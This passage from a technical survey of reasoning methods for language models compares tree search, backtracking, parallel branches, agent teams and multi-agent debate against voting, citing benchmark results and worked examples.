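| Ordinary reinforcement learning, 325 steps | 326 | 61.78% |
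| Ordinary reinforcement learning, 785 steps | 789 | 62.08% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, 1,875 steps | 1,883 | 62.02% |
| DeepSearch, 50 steps | 330 | 62.95% |

With about 330 GPU hours each, tree search scored 1.17 points higher than ordinary training. The paper also claims a 72-fold gain in efficiency over the 24,000 hours used to train the starting model. That comparison is misleading because DeepSearch started from that model and so depended on its earlier training.

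The results depended heavily on how the search was done. The team's first, plain version of tree search lowered accuracy to 60.27%, which fits DeepSeek's experience. Training on a random wrong path instead of the most confident one reduced the final score to 62.09%, about the same as longer ordinary training. These results make tree search in training look promising for small models that have stopped improving, but they do not show that it would have helped DeepSeek, whose model was far larger and still improving.

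Other methods use trees to make the model's solutions more varied. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) gives harder problems more samples and rewards branches that differ from their neighbours, and it reports better coverage on mathematics benchmarks. *Tree Sampling for Reinforcement Learning in Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs* (2026) returns to DeepSeek's question of what counts as a step. It divides each response into an idea for an algorithm and the code that implements it, then tries several programs for each idea and scores the idea by how well those programs perform. This division suits algorithm design, but a general chain of thought often has no natural place to divide it.

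### Backtracking against independent attempts

The Countdown experiment left open whether one long search is better than several short attempts. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) tested this on two kinds of puzzle. They trained one small model on depth-first search traces and another on correct solutions only. At test time, the first model wrote a single chain of up to 4,096 tokens. The second made several independent attempts using the same total computation, and a puzzle counted as solved if any attempt was right.

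| | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzle | Four numbers, 1,152 possible paths | 9 × 9 grid, about 20 of 81 cells filled |
| Model size | 17 million parameters | 38 million parameters |
| Training searches that reached a solution | 57% | 98% |
| Better at equal cost | Independent attempts | Backtracking |

The second model's advantage on Countdown reverses the result of Gandhi and colleagues, who found that the backtracking model did better when each model wrote only one response. The backtracking model had learned to search inefficiently from its training traces, and making it larger did not help. The second model usually found a solution within ten attempts.

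The depth of the tree helps explain the difference between the puzzles. A Countdown solution has three steps, while a Sudoku solution fills about 60 cells. If a model got each step right with probability 0.95 and never corrected itself, it would complete 86% of the Countdown puzzles but only about 5% of the Sudoku grids. Starting again after every mistake therefore takes little computation in Countdown but a great deal in Sudoku.

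After reinforcement learning with GRPO, the backtracking model solved nearly 70% of the Countdown puzzles with its full token limit, compared with 57% for the original search. It no longer followed that search closely, so the rewards had helped it find better strategies. The other model became much better at its first attempt, solving just over 40%, but its attempts became so similar that making more of them helped little. The backtracking model after GRPO was about as good as the other model had been with many attempts before GRPO.

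Qin and colleagues trained tiny models on puzzles with exact checkers, so the results may not carry over to large models. On competition problems from 2024, R1 solved 61.8% with an average of 8,793 tokens. GPT-4o, an ordinary model, solved 24.7% with 711 tokens. Taking a vote over 16 GPT-4o answers barely improved that score, although it used more tokens than R1. The comparison favours long chains, but the two models also differ in much of their training.

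Long chains and independent attempts also work well together. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single chain keeps no competing branch, so the model can recover from an early misunderstanding only by revising its own text. R1 does not always recover. Voting over 64 chains raised its score on AIME 2024 from 79.8% to 86.7%, and at least one of the 64 chains was right on 90.0% of the problems.

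### Switching too early and continuing too long

A model that manages its own search can abandon a good idea too soon. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) counted how often early reasoning models changed direction with words such as "alternatively". They did so more often in wrong answers and on harder problems. *SmartSwitch* (2025) found the same pattern when it counted ideas that a model dropped within 100 tokens. Neither result proves that switching causes the errors, because the difficulty of a problem could cause both.

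Models can also make the opposite mistake and keep reasoning after they have found the answer. R1 adjusts the length of its reasoning to some extent, using fewer than 7,000 tokens on the easier competition problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. But its developers acknowledge that it still reasons too long about simple questions.

Ling, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search*, try to correct both faults by searching over the first word of each step. At the end of a step, their program scores possible openings for the next one, such as "Wait", "So" and "Then", by how likely a larger model would be to choose them and how far they seem to advance the solution. They tested this on two small models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. Across four benchmarks, the models' average accuracy rose by 4.0 and 3.5 points, and their responses became about 22% shorter.

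However, the experiment cut off every response at 4,096 tokens. Under that limit, the smaller model scored 40.0% on AMC 2023, a mathematics contest, without the new method, while Wu and colleagues measured 72.8% for the same model. Many chains probably reached the limit before they reached an answer, so some of the new method's gain may come from finishing within the limit.

### Whether the written search produces the answer

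Several experiments show that the written steps influence the answer. When Liao and colleagues changed a number in an otherwise correct first step, the model usually reached a wrong answer. Ling and colleagues had a larger model write the first token of each step and a smaller model write the rest. The larger model's tokens made up only 2.9% of the text, but average accuracy rose by 6.2%. Neither change should have had much effect if the answer were already fixed before the steps were written.

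The text leaves out some of the computation, though. In one of their Countdown experiments, Qin and colleagues left the last step of each branch out of the training traces. The model trained on these shortened traces solved every puzzle that the original backtracking model had solved, and some more, so it could do part of the search without writing it down. The models that Silver and colleagues tested sometimes corrected a planted error without mentioning it. A successful written search also does not always determine the result, since Qwen3-8B sometimes wrote a correct solution to the Game of 24 and then gave a different one as its answer.

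Models can also switch from one answer to another without writing any text. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied a model that repeats its internal computation several times before it answers a multiple-choice question. The study counted a reversal when the model favoured one option for at least three repetitions and later settled on another for at least three. Reversals occurred on 32% of questions, and accuracy on those questions was 34% higher than on the rest. In 72% of the reversals, the rejected option was the wrong answer most similar in meaning to the question, compared with 25% expected by chance. The paper concludes that the reversals caused the higher accuracy, but the questions with reversals may also have differed in other ways. The model was also built to reason without text, so the result does not show how much of the reasoning in R1 or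 o1 is unwritten.

The conversational tone of R1's chains is weak evidence about how it reaches an answer, because DeepSeek chose that style for some of the training examples. The reward for R1-Zero also did not require accurate or complete reasoning, as long as the answer was right. A written chain can help a reader find the step where a solution went wrong, but it cannot show that the model considered no other options.

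## Parallel branches in frontier models

A model that writes one long chain of reasoning tries its ideas one after another, and the user waits for all of them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now also offer systems that follow several lines of reasoning at once. Each of these branches can attempt the whole problem or do one part of it. When every branch attempts the whole problem, only one has to succeed, but when the branches divide the work, they all do. If four branches each succeed with probability 0.8, independently of the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.8% (1 − 0.2⁴), but the chance that all four succeed is only 41% (0.8⁴). A system that divides a task therefore has to detect failed parts and repeat them, while a system that makes several attempts at the whole problem has to choose between the results or combine them.

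### Waiting time and total computation

Suppose a model writes 100 tokens a second in each branch, and four chains come to 2,000, 3,000, 3,000 and 8,000 tokens:

| | Tokens written | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| One chain of average length | 4,000 | 40 seconds |
| Four chains, one after another | 16,000 | 160 seconds |
| Four chains at once | 16,000 | 80 seconds |
| Four chains at once, then a merged answer of 1,000 tokens | 17,000 | 90 seconds |

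Running the four chains in parallel halves the wait compared with running them in sequence, because the user waits only for the longest one, but the hardware still has to produce every token. The wait is also longer than for a single average chain, since one of the four is likely to be long.

Dividing a task can save more time, up to a limit. If a share q of the work has to happen in order, n branches can at best reduce the waiting time to

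q + (1 − q) / n

of what it was. With q = 0.2, four branches reduce it to 40%, and a thousand branches reduce it only to about 20%.

### Google's Deep Think

In July 2025 Google DeepMind announced that an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think had scored 35 of 42 points at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. It solved five of the six problems within the contest's time limit and in ordinary language, without the translation into formal language that AlphaProof had needed a year earlier.

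Google calls the method "parallel thinking" and describes it as exploring several possible solutions at once and combining them before the final answer. When it released a faster version to subscribers in August 2025, it added that the model can revise and combine ideas along the way, which suggests that information passes between branches before they finish. Google did not disclose the number of branches, how any information passed between them, or whether the model itself or a separate scorer chose among them.

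The announcement also gave no Olympiad score for the same model with a single branch. Google had trained this version with new reinforcement learning methods and given it a collection of good solutions and general hints for Olympiad problems. Any of these could explain part of the result. The faster version reached only bronze level on the same problems in Google's own tests, but it differed in more than the number of branches.

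### OpenAI's pro and ultra modes

OpenAI has disclosed less about its pro modes, which use extra computation on each answer. It did not reveal the algorithm when it launched the first one with o1 in December 2024, according to the newsletter article *Higher Reasoning*. OpenAI introduced GPT-5 pro in 2025 as a version with "extended reasoning", and its developer page, *GPT-5 pro*, adds only that the model uses more computation "to think harder". The GPT-5 system card states more specifically that the pro setting uses parallel computation when it answers.

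Outsiders can only infer the rest. They often assume that a pro mode samples several chains and has a model pick or merge them, which would make it a form of best-of-n. GPT-5 pro cost $120 per million output tokens, twelve times as much as ordinary GPT-5 at launch. A dozen hidden branches could explain the difference, but so could a few long ones or a higher profit margin.

Missing token counts also prevent a comparison at equal token use. The Decoder reports that an OpenAI paper listed about 33,200 tokens per task for GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting but no figure for the Pro runs. OpenAI wrote that no comparable count was available, but The Decoder thinks it more likely that the company did not want to share the numbers.

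OpenAI has disclosed more about ultra mode, which it introduced with GPT-5.6 Sol in mid-2026. In this mode, the model divides a request among *subagents*, which are further copies of a model. According to algeriatech.news, there are four by default, and they raised the score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, from 88.8% to 91.9% while using about four times as many tokens. Tosea, a software company that reproduced OpenAI's results table, gives the same scores and cautions against comparing the higher one directly with single-agent scores. Ultra mode reduced failures by a little over a quarter. The scores do not show whether four independent attempts, with a good way to choose among them, would have done as well.

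### Anthropic's teams of agents

Anthropic has published much more about its teams of *agents*, models that work in a loop with tools such as a file editor. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic reports that the work took 11 days and about 6 billion output tokens, and produced 13 million lines of Lean code.

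The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The team then moved them to Prove2Me, a platform built by the Columbia University group DAPLab. DAPLab (2026) describes it as a tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. Agents could look up which statements still needed a proof and search for earlier results to reuse. As in AlphaProof's search, a statement is proved only when all the statements it depends on are proved. Lean checks each proof, so the team needs no vote.

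In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, agents still had to judge whether a statement was worth trying to prove. Other agents usually checked a statement before anyone worked on it, which caught several false ones early. Agents could also correct one another, which independent chains cannot do. On the third day, one agent pointed out an error in another's claim about the denominators of certain coefficients. The second agent worked through an example, agreed and gave up its planned proof.

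*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run with 1,000 agents and no special platform. One lead agent divided the work among 999 helpers, which used a shared database to claim tasks and leave notes. They submitted proofs to a common repository, where a grader checked them. The team finished in 28.7 hours, used a third of the output tokens, and produced a proof one-seventh as long. At the same average pace, a single agent would need more than three years to write that much text.

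The lower token count doesn't show that a larger team is more efficient, because the agents ran on a newer model and started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas from the first run. Larger teams also cause practical problems. When Martin's team ran 100 agents on one shared machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power.

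In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into machine instructions. After nearly 2,000 sessions and $20,000 in fees, it could compile the core of the Linux operating system for three types of processor. Like the Fermat runs, this project shows that a team can finish a very large job, but it doesn't show how far one agent would have got with the same budget.

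Anthropic has reported one direct comparison between a single agent and a team, on finding bugs hidden in a body of code. According to Le Fil IA's *Claude d'Anthropic peut désormais orchestrer jusqu'à 1 000 agents IA en parallèle* (2026), an automated French summary of an article in The Decoder, a single agent found at most 27 of 70 bugs, while a lead agent with subagents consistently found 66. The task suits a team because agents can search different files without waiting for one another. The summary gives no costs, so part of the gain may come from reading the code more thoroughly.

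### One agent against a team

The best independent evidence is Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), which compared how single agents and teams of agents built 50 web applications from written specifications. Other agents tested each application by clicking through it, and the score is the share of tests it passed. In a team, the lead agent could run up to five subagents at once. "Effort" is a setting for how much the model reasons.

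| Model and effort | Score, one agent / team | Cost per app, one agent / team | Minutes, one agent / team |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | 77.6% / 84.9% | $1.22 / $3.07 | 12.4 / 11.9 |
| GPT-6 Sol, maximum | 89.0% / 90.4% | $4.82 / $8.54 | 38.4 / 27.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5% / 91.2% | $4.08 / $9.10 | 20.3 / 26.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8% / 93.2% | $23.77 / $122 | 74.7 / 174.1 |

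Only the first gain, of 7.3 points, was statistically significant. For GPT-6 Sol, raising a single agent's effort improved the score more than adding a team did, but it cost 1.6 times as much as the medium-effort team and took three times as long. Each setup ran only once, and other kinds of work may suit teams better.

Most of the extra cost came from reading, because every subagent keeps its own copy of the specification and its notes, and the program resends that text with each call. At maximum effort, Opus's subagents read a median of 224 million stored tokens per application, compared with 55 million for the single agent.

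Waiting times depended heavily on how the lead agent divided the work. GPT-6 Sol's lead split the application among subagents within the first few minutes. Opus's lead usually wrote a plan for how the parts should fit together, then sent out builders and testers in successive waves. Much of the work was therefore sequential, and Opus's teams took up to 2.3 times as long as a single agent.

### Training a model to write a tree

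In these products, a lead agent or an undisclosed procedure controls the branches. Researchers have also published methods that train a model to branch. Kim, Doo and Seo (2026), in *TSLM*, short for Tree-Structured Language Modeling, trained Llama-3-8B to list several next steps and mark each one as open, a dead end or a solution. The puzzle with 2, 5 and 7 would run roughly like this:

1. From the starting numbers, the model writes 2 × 7 = 14, 5 + 7 = 12 and 2 × 5 = 10 in a single list, and marks all three as open.
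2. The program copies each open step into a separate text, so that the model can continue all three at the same time.
3. After 2 × 7 = 14, the model writes 14 + 5 = 19 and 14 − 5 = 9, and marks both as dead ends.
4. After 5 + 7 = 12, it writes 12 + 2 = 14, a dead end, and 12 × 2 = 24, which it marks as the solution. The program stops.

When the model writes 12 × 2 = 24, its text contains the problem, the step 5 + 7 = 12 and the other continuation of that step, but nothing from the branch that began with 2 × 7. In Stream of Search, by contrast, every failed branch stays in the chain. The model also marks each step as it writes it, which replaces the separate evaluator in Tree of Thoughts.

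The training examples are complete search trees, including the failed branches. A program can build such trees for puzzles with fixed rules. For school mathematics, Kim and colleagues had a language model propose the branches, and they added the known solution to each tree. They compared their method with four others based on the same model. One was trained only on correct solutions, another was trained to write the whole search in one chain, as in Stream of Search, and a third used GRPO, the reinforcement learning method behind DeepSeek-R1.

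| Task | Solutions only | Search in one chain | GRPO | TSLM | Tree of Thoughts, any of 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 17.0% | 47.0% | 15.0% | 100% | 32.0% |
| Routes on grids up to 10 × 10 | 78.2% | 99.7% | 24.0% | 100% | 95.0% |
| Routes on grids up to 20 × 20 | 33.0% | 81.1% | 6.0% | 91.5% | 42.7% |
| GSM8K | 55.8% | 55.9% | 60.8% | 61.6% | 62.3% |
| PrOntoQA | 99.7% | 97.5% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |

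The second and fourth columns are the most useful to compare, because both models learned from searches. Separating the branches raised the score on the Game of 24 from 47% to 100%. It also helped on grids larger than any in the training examples. One likely reason is that a full search of the puzzle produces a very long chain, in which the model can easily confuse numbers from different branches.

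The other comparisons are less even. The paper counts TSLM's result as a single attempt, although the program opens branches until one reaches a solution. Tree of Thoughts had a hundred finished attempts, but its generator had learned only from correct solutions and had not been trained to propose varied steps. On GSM8K, where no fixed rules define the tree, TSLM beat GRPO by less than one point. When a problem counted as solved if any finished branch was right, TSLM scored 67.2% with five steps per state and 71.1% with ten, but reaching those scores in practice would require a way to identify the right branch.

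TSLM also recognised 97 of 100 unsolvable Game of 24 puzzles by running out of open branches, while the other trained models almost always gave a false answer. But running out of branches does not prove that a puzzle is unsolvable, because the program follows only the first five steps the model lists at each state, and a puzzle can have up to 36 opening steps.

Training on whole trees takes more computation than training on single solutions, by a factor of the average tree size. The method also needs problems with checkable answers, so it would be hard to apply to creative writing.

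### Forking, joining and combining

*Learning Adaptive Parallel Reasoning with Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) lets the model choose when to branch, since a full tree is unnecessary when only part of a problem benefits from branching. At any point in its reasoning, the main branch can start several child branches, each with a short instruction. The child branches run in parallel, without access to one another's text, and each returns only a brief result. The main branch continues from those results, so the failed attempts take up none of its context window.

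Pan and colleagues trained a small model on examples from a conventional search program, then used reinforcement learning to teach it when to fork into parallel branches. With a limit of about 4,000 tokens per branch, it solved 83.4% of Countdown puzzles, compared with 60.0% for a model that searched in one chain. That comparison favours forking because each branch has its own token limit. Forking still did better when both models were limited to 20,000 tokens in total (80.1% to 66.6%) and when both took about five seconds (75.2% to 57.3%). The puzzle is simple and the model is small, but few other studies control for both total tokens and waiting time.

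*Parallel-R1* (2025) applied a similar idea to competition mathematics. The model learned the format for parallel branches on easy problems, then trained on harder ones with reinforcement learning. It was 8.4% more accurate than a model trained in the same way to write one chain. The model used branches to explore different approaches early in training, and later mostly to check an answer it already had.

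Recursive self-aggregation, which Venkatraman and colleagues published in 2025, needs no special training. The program samples a set of complete chains, gives the model small random groups of them, and asks it to write an improved solution from each group. The new solutions form the next set, and the process repeats. With 16 chains and ten rounds, the model writes 160 chains, but it writes each round's chains in parallel, so the user waits only about as long as ten chains take in sequence. A new solution can combine correct steps from different failed chains, which a vote over final answers cannot do. With this method, a 4-billion-parameter model performed about as well as DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. However, the model may copy an error that several chains share. The method closely resembles multi-agent debate ("Debate among copies of a model").

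### Stopping when the branches agree

When parallel branches are combined only by voting, many of their tokens are unnecessary. *Parallel-Probe* (Zheng, Huang et al., 2026) interrupted the branches every 500 tokens and made each one give an answer based on its reasoning so far. On average, the answer that eventually won the vote first took the lead at 31% of the longest branch's length.

Their program uses this in two ways. It stops all the branches when the most common answer has stayed the same for several checks, and it drops any branch that has disagreed with the majority for several checks in a row. During a warm-up period it does neither. In this invented example, the program drops a branch after two disagreements and stops after three checks with the same majority:

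| Check | Branch A | Branch B | Branch C | Branch D | Most common | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 15 | 9 | 15 | 15 | Continue |
| 2 | 12 | 15 | 12 | 9 | 12 | Continue |
| 3 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 9 | 12 | Drop D |
| 4 | 12 | 12 | 12 | – | 12 | Stop and answer 12 |

The table below gives averages for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small reasoning model, over three sets of competition problems. The middle column shows the number of tokens a user has to wait for.

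| Method | Accuracy | Tokens in sequence | Tokens in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote over 64 parallel chains | 22.8% | 31,600 | 945,700 |
| Chains one at a time, stopping early | 22.8% | 680,000 | 680,000 |
| Chains in batches, stopping early | 22.8% | 181,400 | 926,500 |
| Parallel-Probe | 23.3% | 20,300 | 735,300 |

Sampling one chain at a time used the fewest tokens because the program could stop once enough answers agreed, but the user would wait more than twenty times as long as with the parallel vote. Parallel-Probe used 22% fewer tokens than the full vote and cut the wait by 36%. Zheng and colleagues calculated these reductions by replaying stored chains and counting tokens, so the time saved on real hardware could differ.

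The early stop cannot correct a wrong majority. If the right answer in the example were 9, the program would drop the only branch still giving it.

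## Debate among copies of a model

In *multi-agent debate*, several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own, usually for a fixed number of rounds before a vote. Debate is meant to let a copy correct a wrong answer after reading a better argument, which parallel branches that only vote cannot do. In most tests so far, the vote has provided most of the benefit, though debate adds to it under some conditions.

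### Three copies and two rounds

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, tested the idea in May 2023 on GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. Their standard set-up had three copies, called agents, and two rounds, without any training:

1. Each agent answers the question separately.
2. The program shows each agent the others' answers and asks it to use them as advice for an updated answer.
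3. After the last round, the program takes the answer that most agents give.

Agents agreed sooner when the prompt encouraged them to rely on the others, but they reached better answers when it encouraged them to keep their own answers for longer.

The tasks included arithmetic with six numbers, GSM8K, short biographies of 524 computer scientists, and chess. The team checked the model's statements in the biographies against known facts. In one chess task, the model had to give a legal move.

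| GPT-3.5, May 2023 | One answer | One agent reviewing itself | Vote of three | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.0% | 72.1% | 69.0% | 81.8% |
| GSM8K | 77.0% | 75.0% | 81.0% | 85.0% |
| Biographies | 66.0% | 68.3% | – | 73.8% |
| Legal chess moves | 29.3% | 38.8% | – | 45.2% |

Debate scored four percentage points higher than the vote on about 100 GSM8K problems, a difference that could be due to chance. The vote also used fewer answers. The arithmetic result is stronger, but all these scores are now out of date. Later in 2023, GPT-4 did better on GSM8K with a single answer.

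Sometimes every agent started with a wrong answer and the debate still ended with the right one. In one problem, someone downloads a 200 GB file at 2 GB a minute. After 40% of the download, the computer restarts, which takes 20 minutes, and the download has to begin again. One agent first answered 120 minutes, which omits the 40 minutes of downloading before the restart, and the other answered 100, which covers only the final download. After reading each other's work, the agents reached the correct total, 40 + 20 + 100 = 160 minutes. A vote on their first answers could not have returned 160, because neither agent had proposed it.

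The two agents in this example were different models, ChatGPT and Google's Bard. Together they solved 17 of 20 such problems, compared with 14 for ChatGPT alone and 11 for Bard alone. This suggests that mixing models helps, but the lead over ChatGPT is three problems, and the extra round of revision may account for some of it.

### Opposing roles and a judge

In the same month, Liang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, gave the agents opposing roles. They had noticed that a model reviewing its own answer rarely changes it, even when the answer is wrong. One debater answers, a second has instructions to disagree, and a third copy acts as judge. After each round, the judge either accepts an answer or lets the debate continue, for up to three rounds.

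One of their questions is how many times a circle turns when it rolls once around the outside of another circle with three times its radius. The answer is four, because if the small circle has radius r, its centre travels around a circle of radius 4r. A single chain gave the more obvious answer of three, which is the ratio of the circumferences, and reviewing it did not help. In the debate, the second agent pointed out that travelling around the larger circle adds one more turn, and the judge accepted four.

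On 200 questions with similarly tempting wrong answers, GPT-3.5 scored 26.0% with one answer, 29.5% with self-consistency and 37.0% with debate. GPT-4 scored 51.0% with one answer, so a better model helped more than debate did. Self-consistency may also have been a weak baseline, since the team says it ran its experiments at temperature zero, where voting adds little.

Agents told to disagree on every point did worse than agents given a milder instruction. On a translation task, raising the number of debaters from two to four lowered the average human rating from 3.69 to 3.49 out of 5. Liang and colleagues read some of these debates and found that the agents lost track of one another's views as the text grew longer.

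The judge also created a problem when the debaters were different models. With GPT-4 as judge, the GPT-4 debater won 136 to 52 when it spoke second and 120 to 77 when it spoke first. The paper interprets this as favouritism towards the judge's own model. But GPT-4 was also the better model, so an impartial judge should have chosen its answers more often too. The judge in this design only settles on an answer, whereas other forms of debate aim to help a judge weaker than the debaters ("Debate before a judge").

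### Whole answers instead of partial ones

Agents in a debate start with complete answers and may rewrite all of them in each round, so they can still correct an early mistake. Monte Carlo self-refine and recursive self-aggregation also allow this. Tree search, by contrast, extends partial solutions and drops weak ones before they are complete.

Debate usually doesn't save earlier states to return to. If the other agents persuade the only one with the right answer to change it, that answer is lost, much as when a narrow beam search drops the right branch. Some systems combine debate with tree search by running a debate between several trees ("Tree search with written self-criticism: Language Agent Tree Search").

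Adding agents also increases the amount of text they have to read. If each of n agents reads all n answers, including its own, the program supplies n² answers in every round. With 300-token answers, three agents read 2,700 tokens in total per round, and five read 7,500.

### When the expected belief stays the same

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) proposed a mathematical model in which debate does not help on average. Each agent has a positive weight for every possible answer. Its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total weight, and it gives the answer with that probability. After reading the other agents' answers, it adds 1 to an answer's weight each time that answer appears.

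Suppose an agent has a weight of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 3/5 = 0.6. It reads three answers, each right with probability 0.6, independently of the others:

| Right answers among the three | Probability | New belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 3/8 = 0.375 |
| 1 | 28.8% | 4/8 = 0.5 |
| 2 | 43.2% | 5/8 = 0.625 |
| 3 | 21.6% | 6/8 = 0.75 |

The belief rises in almost two-thirds of cases, but the falls are larger. On average the agent reads 1.8 right answers, so its expected new belief is (3 + 1.8) / (5 + 3) = 0.6, the same as before. In general, if the agent's total weight is S, its belief is p, and it reads n answers that are right with average probability p, then

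expected new belief = (S·p + n·p) / (S + n) = p

A *martingale* is a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value. The theorem requires the agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads. This is true at the start if all the agents are identical, and it remains true if they all read the same answers.

The more important assumption is that agents only count answers. A careful proof and a lucky guess each add 1 to an answer's count, so the model leaves out debate's supposed benefit. The theorem therefore shows what happens if agents ignore the quality of one another's arguments, but only experiments can show whether they do.

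Debate can do worse than a vote among independent answers even if it leaves the agents' average accuracy unchanged. In the earlier example of self-consistency, voting raised the accuracy of five independent answers from 60% to 68.3%. If debate makes all five agents agree without changing their average accuracy, the final vote is right only 60% of the time, because voting among five identical answers is no more accurate than using one of them.

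### The comparison with voting

Choi and colleagues compared debate with a vote among five initial answers on seven benchmarks. In the debates, every agent read all the others' answers. The table below gives their average results for the two mathematics sets (simple arithmetic and GSM8K) and for the other five, which cover medicine, formal logic, common sense, sentence completion and labelling people's preferences.

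| Model and benchmarks | One answer | Vote of five | Debate, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 84.3% | 96.5% | 82.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, other five | 67.2% | 69.1% | 70.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 73.6% | 88.2% | 80.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, other five | 57.4% | 66.1% | 64.7% |

Averaged over all seven benchmarks, the vote beat debate by about three percentage points with both models. Nearly all of this gap comes from mathematics. On the other five sets, debate was slightly better with Qwen and slightly worse with Llama, which is about what we would expect if debate neither helped nor hurt. On mathematics, debate seems to have hurt Qwen, since it scored lower than a single answer. Longer debates were usually worse. On simple arithmetic, Qwen scored 76% after two rounds and 67% after three.

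Some of the mathematics scores may be unreliable. With one answer per question, Qwen2.5-32B scored 75.7% on GSM8K, below the smaller 7B model's 87.1%, so the program may have misread some answers. With the 32B model, a vote and a two-round debate scored almost the same, at 94.3% and 94.0%.

The theorem suggests protecting right answers from the influence of wrong ones. When the team used the true answers to stop agents from abandoning a right answer, Qwen's average score after five rounds rose from about 71% to 83%. The true answers aren't available in practice, so the team also tried using the majority answer instead. In one version, an agent keeps any answer that matches the majority. After two rounds, this version scored 76.3%, better than ordinary debate but slightly below the plain vote at 76.9%.

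Choi and colleagues cite other studies in which well-prompted single agents matched or beat debate, extra rounds reduced accuracy, and agents settled on the majority view even when it was a common misconception. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2025 evaluations, one led by Wynn and the other by Wu, in which debate often did no better than a majority vote and could do worse over several rounds. Wu's team argued that agents struggle to recognise and ignore poor contributions.

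Across 62 datasets, Zhu and colleagues found that debate tended to help more on harder datasets, where accuracy was low, and that agents' initial answers also varied more on those datasets. On individual questions, however, the correlation between variety and the gain from debate was only 0.07 for one model and 0.02 for the other, so variety alone predicts very little of the gain.

Assigning different roles may help on specialised questions. When Choi's team had copies of Qwen2.5-7B answer medical questions as a doctor, a psychologist and other professionals, debate scored 84.2% and voting 82.4%, a difference of about five questions out of 272. On GSM8K, debate with assigned roles was again much worse than voting. Changing the role in a prompt is a weaker test than combining different models, because every agent still has the same knowledge.

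### More varied answers and trained confidence

The theorem does not rule out better forms of debate. Hu and colleagues (2025) prove, under different assumptions, that debate beats a majority vote. They assume that agents treat one another's answers as evidence about an underlying concept, and that at least one agent starts with an answer that clearly fits the right concept. Later researchers have tried to create conditions like these.

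Zhu and colleagues changed both the starting answers and the way agents use them. First, they sample ten answers and start the debate with five that are as different as possible. This raised the share of questions with at least one right starting answer from 79% to 91% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 74% to 90% for Llama-3.1-8B. But the selection can also remove a majority for the right answer. If seven of ten samples agree on the right answer and the other three differ from one another, the debate starts with only two right answers out of five. On the full MMLU benchmark, which covers 57 subjects, this step alone scored below a plain vote with both models.

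Second, each agent states its confidence from 0 to 10. The team used reinforcement learning to make these scores more accurate. For confidence w, rescaled to between 0 and 1, the reward is proportional to ln w for a right answer and ln(1 − w) for a wrong one. At w = 0.9 these logarithms are −0.11 and −2.30, so compared with an unsure answer, a confident one loses far more reward when wrong than it gains when right. The same training also rewards agents for reaching the right answer after reading other agents' answers and confidence scores.

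If confidence tends to be higher when answers are right, right answers count for more and the expected belief increases. In the earlier example, suppose each right answer adds 2 to the agent's weight and each wrong one adds 1. The possible new beliefs are then 3/8, 5/9, 7/10 and 9/11, and their expected value is about 0.66 instead of 0.6.

With both changes, debate beat a vote of five on all six benchmarks with both models. The average gain was 1.7 percentage points for Qwen and 2.4 for Llama, whereas ordinary debate scored below the vote on average. However, the comparison favours debate because its five agents wrote answers over five rounds. The main results also omit a vote among copies of the trained model, which may have become better at answering alone.

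### Training a model to judge other answers

*Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares voting and debate with the same trained model. During reinforcement learning, the model first answers a problem several times. The program then shows the model two of its own solutions, preferably one with the most common answer and one with the second most common, and rewards it for reaching the right answer. To succeed, the model has to work out which solution is wrong.

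| Qwen3-8B-Base, average of four mathematics benchmarks | Vote of five | Debate, one round | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 54.2% | 53.6% | −0.6 |
| With debate training | 56.7% | 61.6% | +4.9 |

This is good evidence that models can learn to benefit from other answers. The two smaller models in the study improved less, with final gains over voting of 3.5 and 1.7 points. The same 8-billion-parameter model scored 65.0% when it voted over separate answers, using 32 answers on three of the benchmarks and four on the other. The debate used only ten answers, but its second-round prompts were longer, so the result doesn't show which method is better for the same amount of computation (see "The methods compared at equal cost").

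Liu and colleagues add a term to the theorem for an agent's own assessment of the arguments. Suppose the agent in the earlier example also adds 1 to the weight of the right answer because it has found the error in the other answer. Its expected belief is now (3 + 1 + 1.8) / (5 + 1 + 3) = 0.644. If the same thing happens in the next round, the gain is only about 0.027, because the agent's total weight has grown and each addition matters less.

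This helps to explain why extra rounds stop helping, and agreement among the agents makes the problem worse. If the correlation between any two answers is ρ, a vote of N agents is worth roughly as much as a vote of

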